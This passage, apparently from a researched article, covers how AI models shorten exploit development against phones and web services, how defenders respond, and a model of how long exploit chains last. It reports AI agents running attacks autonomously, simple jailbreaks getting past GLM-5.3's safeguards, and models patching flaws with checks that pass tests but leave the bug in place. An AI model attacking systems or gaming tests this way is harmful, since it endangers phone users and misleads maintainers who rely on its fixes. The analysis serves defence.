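States and spyware companies already have specialists, private techniques and phones to test on. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect AI to shorten these specialists' work from months to weeks, days or even hours. These attackers also have the most to lose, because their stock of secret flaws loses value when defenders find flaws faster.

Small skilled teams probably gain the most relative to what they could do before, because a model can supply some of the expertise they lack. It did so for XBOW's one researcher and for Calif, and it could do the same for a new spyware company.

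Criminals can benefit by using leaked kits or turning patches into exploits, without building anything new. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect the groups that now attack desktop computers with ransomware to attack iPhones too, if AI makes that cheap and easy enough.

Novices have gained the least from AI so far, at least against phones. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Someone who can't tell a working exploit from a broken one needs a reliable automatic test, which is much harder to set up for a phone than for a web server.

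### The rest of the attack

A working exploit chain still has to reach the victim. The attackers Sekoia described had to compromise websites first, and WeWorm had to come from an account on the victim's friend list.

The attacker then has to avoid being noticed, which is harder on a phone than on a server that can survive many failed attempts. The stolen data also has to be useful, and somebody has to sort through it. AI could help with the sorting, since a model can read thousands of messages faster than an analyst can. Otto lists summarising stolen data among the ways attackers have already used AI.

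Attackers have also used AI on phones they could already get into. According to Secure Blink, an Android backdoor called PROMPTSPY sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model, which replies with taps and swipes for the malware to carry out. PROMPTSPY reads the screen through Android's accessibility features, which exist to help people with disabilities, so it doesn't need a kernel exploit to do this. The Next Web reports that Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play Store.

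Tests of whole attacks produce different results from tests of single exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One of these involves 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The simulated networks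 also lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, both of which make a real attack harder.

Closed models have since gone much further. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network. Nobody had planted a flaw in that network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Models are therefore getting better at the rest of an attack too, though the tests involve company networks, not phones.

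### What attackers have done with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, the first that Google believed was developed with AI. Governments were using AI for related work. The Next Web reports that a China-linked group used Gemini to look for flaws in TP-Link router software, and that a North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

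In November, Google described an attack that it believes ran from start to finish without a human. Its analysts found a system they named exploit_agent on a server the attackers had left exposed. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data from victims, mostly French media, entertainment and education websites.

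Google has not named the group but describes the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code. One comment, an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat", sounds like a chatbot's advice to the person setting up the system.

Two months earlier, Google had reported no fully autonomous attacks of this kind in real use. It thinks attackers may find studying patches more efficient than searching for unknown flaws, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to examine. Exploits can also follow a disclosure quickly. After two flaws in PaperCut's print management software were disclosed, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Attackers were already combining the two flaws. Riley adds that a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits began four days after the disclosure and went on to hit hundreds of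 organisations.

Google counted 22 zero-days in real attacks in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may explain some of the increase, but the count alone can't show how much.

The published accounts of exploit_agent mention no phone exploits. Google's report does cover "phone farms", but these are banks of phones meant to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. Web applications are much better targets for an automated attacker than phones. Their code is often public, the attacker can try thousands of servers, and one flaw may be enough to run commands.

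The NCSC's findings do not seem to concern phones either. The AI-assisted attacks it described involved organisations' internet-facing services, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen more of these attacks since September. The attackers used agent frameworks written for authorised security testing, most prominently Artex. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

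Google and the NCSC say these automated attacks leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

The lack of reported AI-built attacks on phones is only moderately reassuring. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argue that attacks on iPhones often go unseen because Apple gives security companies no proper way to monitor the system. Their company sells phone monitoring, so they have an interest in making this argument, but Coruna did spread to several groups before anyone described it publicly. Investigators who do find an exploit may also be unable to tell whether AI helped write it.

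### GLM-5.3 and the limits of restricting access

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's. Mythos Preview had scored 60%.

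Z.ai and several Chinese security companies also used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android and mobile messaging apps. Those flaws would give someone building a phone exploit chain a place to start, but the announcement didn't describe a complete chain.

At the end of September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2, whose safeguards let it help agents develop exploits.

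CAISI and AISI both judged GLM-5.2 roughly as good at hacking tasks as Opus 4.6. In ExploitGym, the main defences stopped every exploit that Opus 4.6 had built, but not all of Mythos Preview's. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. If these comparisons hold, open models went from roughly Opus 4.6's level to near Mythos Preview's in about two months. The comparisons combine different tests, so they are approximate.

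Companies that keep a model on their own computers can monitor its use, ban customers and improve its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they release a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6.

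Access limits therefore mainly give defenders more time. Before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI put the gap between the best closed models and comparable open ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

That head start helps phone users only if the fixes reach them before it ends. Four months would have been enough for the Pixel 10's video driver flaw, but not for the Dolby or BigWave flaws. Z.ai's two-week delay would have been too short for any of them.

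Limits on closed models are also imperfect. The NCSC says some attackers use illegally resold access to closed models, and XBOW built its Chrome chain with a publicly available one. But GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score shows the best closed models are still well ahead of GLM-5.3, so restricting them keeps some capability from attackers.

### How long a chain lasts

AI also helps defenders find flaws, and a chain stops working when they fix any flaw in it. Suppose defenders take 12 months on average to find each flaw, with the same chance of finding it at every moment, independent of the other flaws. Suppose also that a fix reaches every phone at once.

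Defenders then discover each flaw at a rate of 1/12 per month. A chain of four flaws breaks as soon as they discover any one of them, so it breaks at a rate of 4/12, or 1/3, per month and lasts three months on average. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the average falls to a month and a half, and the chance that the chain still works after six months falls from 13.5% to 1.8%.

But an attacker who has a spare flaw for a broken link can switch to it, as XBOW did. The table shows how much spares help, assuming the attacker can switch immediately and defenders are as likely to discover a spare as a flaw in use.

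| What the attacker has | Flaws needed | Average life | If discovery doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two links, no spares | 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Four links, no spares | 4 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Four links, one spare for each | 8 | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Four links, two spares for each | 12 | 10.2 months | 5.1 months |

A chain with one spare for each link lasts longer when defenders find flaws twice as fast than a chain without spares did at the original rate. If AI makes it easy enough for attackers to find flaws and build exploits that they can keep spares, they may be no worse off when defenders find flaws faster.

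An attacker without spares can build a replacement when a link breaks. If a replacement takes a month and the chain then lasts three months on average, the attacker has a working chain roughly three-quarters of the time. If AI halves both the life of the chain and the time needed to replace a link, the proportion stays the same.

If attackers and defenders use the same models, they will often find the same flaws. This may help defenders, because a flaw that AI finds easily may soon be fixed. Google already knew about one of the flaws XBOW's agents had found, which fits this pattern. Attackers who find flaws in unusual ways would be able to use them for longer.

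Fixes also take time to reach phones, and when they are slow, a defender gains more by speeding them up than by finding flaws faster. Suppose every fix takes six months, slightly less than the Dolby and BigWave flaws needed. The four-flaw chain then lasts nine months on average, with three months until a defender discovers a flaw and six until phones get the fix. Doubling the rate of discovery shortens the total to seven and a half months. Cutting the time for a fix to one month instead shortens it to four.

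### Why repair is slower than discovery

Someone has to check each reported flaw, write a fix, test it and get it onto people's devices. Anthropic's searches turned up about 29,000 candidate flaws, of which reviewers had examined about 6,000. Some of the rest will be false alarms. Maintainers eventually have to deal with the whole list, whereas an attacker can stop after finding a few useful flaws.

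Software makers are fixing far more flaws than they used to. On 3 November 2026, the head of the NCSC said that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel's developers had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Android phone makers have to pass on many of the Linux fixes before attackers can use them.

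AI can write fixes too, but less reliably than it finds flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws from the spring of 2026. These included a Chrome sandbox escape and a Linux kernel privilege escalation, and phone chains often need flaws of both kinds. In some tests the models had to answer in one go, while in others they could test their patches and try again, or explore freely.

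A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Some patches also subtly changed what the program did.

The six flaws were a hard sample because Mierczuk and colleagues chose ones with complicated official fixes. AI models did most of the grading, with people reviewing disagreements. Stronger models have come out since. The researchers still see a use for AI patches when engineers who know the code supervise closely.

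Partial fixes are especially dangerous on phones because they show attackers where to look while leaving even updated phones vulnerable. AI also helps attackers more directly, because an exploit that fails on a test machine does its author little harm, while a bad patch can disrupt millions of phones. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a more general argument by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

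### Defences that don't depend on finding each flaw

A maker can also protect users from undiscovered flaws by removing code from attackers' reach. *Anthropic set Claude on 25 open-source projects and it found 493 flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes using AI to find such code. Claude searched more than five million lines for code exposed to outsiders without good reason and flagged 493 problems. All 11 projects that require a login exposed some code to people who had not logged in. In one program, a setting meant to delay visitors' identity checks had instead disabled them for 21 years.

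These projects did not involve phones, but Google Project Zero's proposal to leave rarely used decoders out of automatic transcription follows the same approach. Denying the Dolby decoder access to the video driver would also have forced the attacker to find another flaw. Needing an extra flaw makes a chain more expensive and shortens its life. In the earlier example, a fifth flaw would reduce the chain's average life from three months to 2.4.

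Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many flaws by checking that a program stays within the memory it has reserved, and by not letting ordinary code use memory after releasing it. A decoder written in such a language would have stopped when the Dolby file caused it to try to write too far. The attacker could still have crashed the decoder, but not taken control of it through this flaw. Such a language would also normally prevent a use-after-free like the one in BigWave, but drivers have to work directly with hardware, and programmers can switch off some of the checks to do that.

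These languages would have helped less with the Pixel 10's video driver, because they have no information about where a chip's registers end. They also can't guarantee that a browser's JavaScript compiler produces safe instructions, even if the compiler is written in Rust. Attackers could still exploit permission and logic errors.

Replacing old code also takes years, and a rewrite can introduce new mistakes. AI could speed up the translation, but 1Password found that models sometimes changed a program's behaviour even when asked only to fix one flaw, so makers have reason to test the new code carefully. They can get much of the benefit sooner by starting with the decoders and drivers that handle data from strangers.
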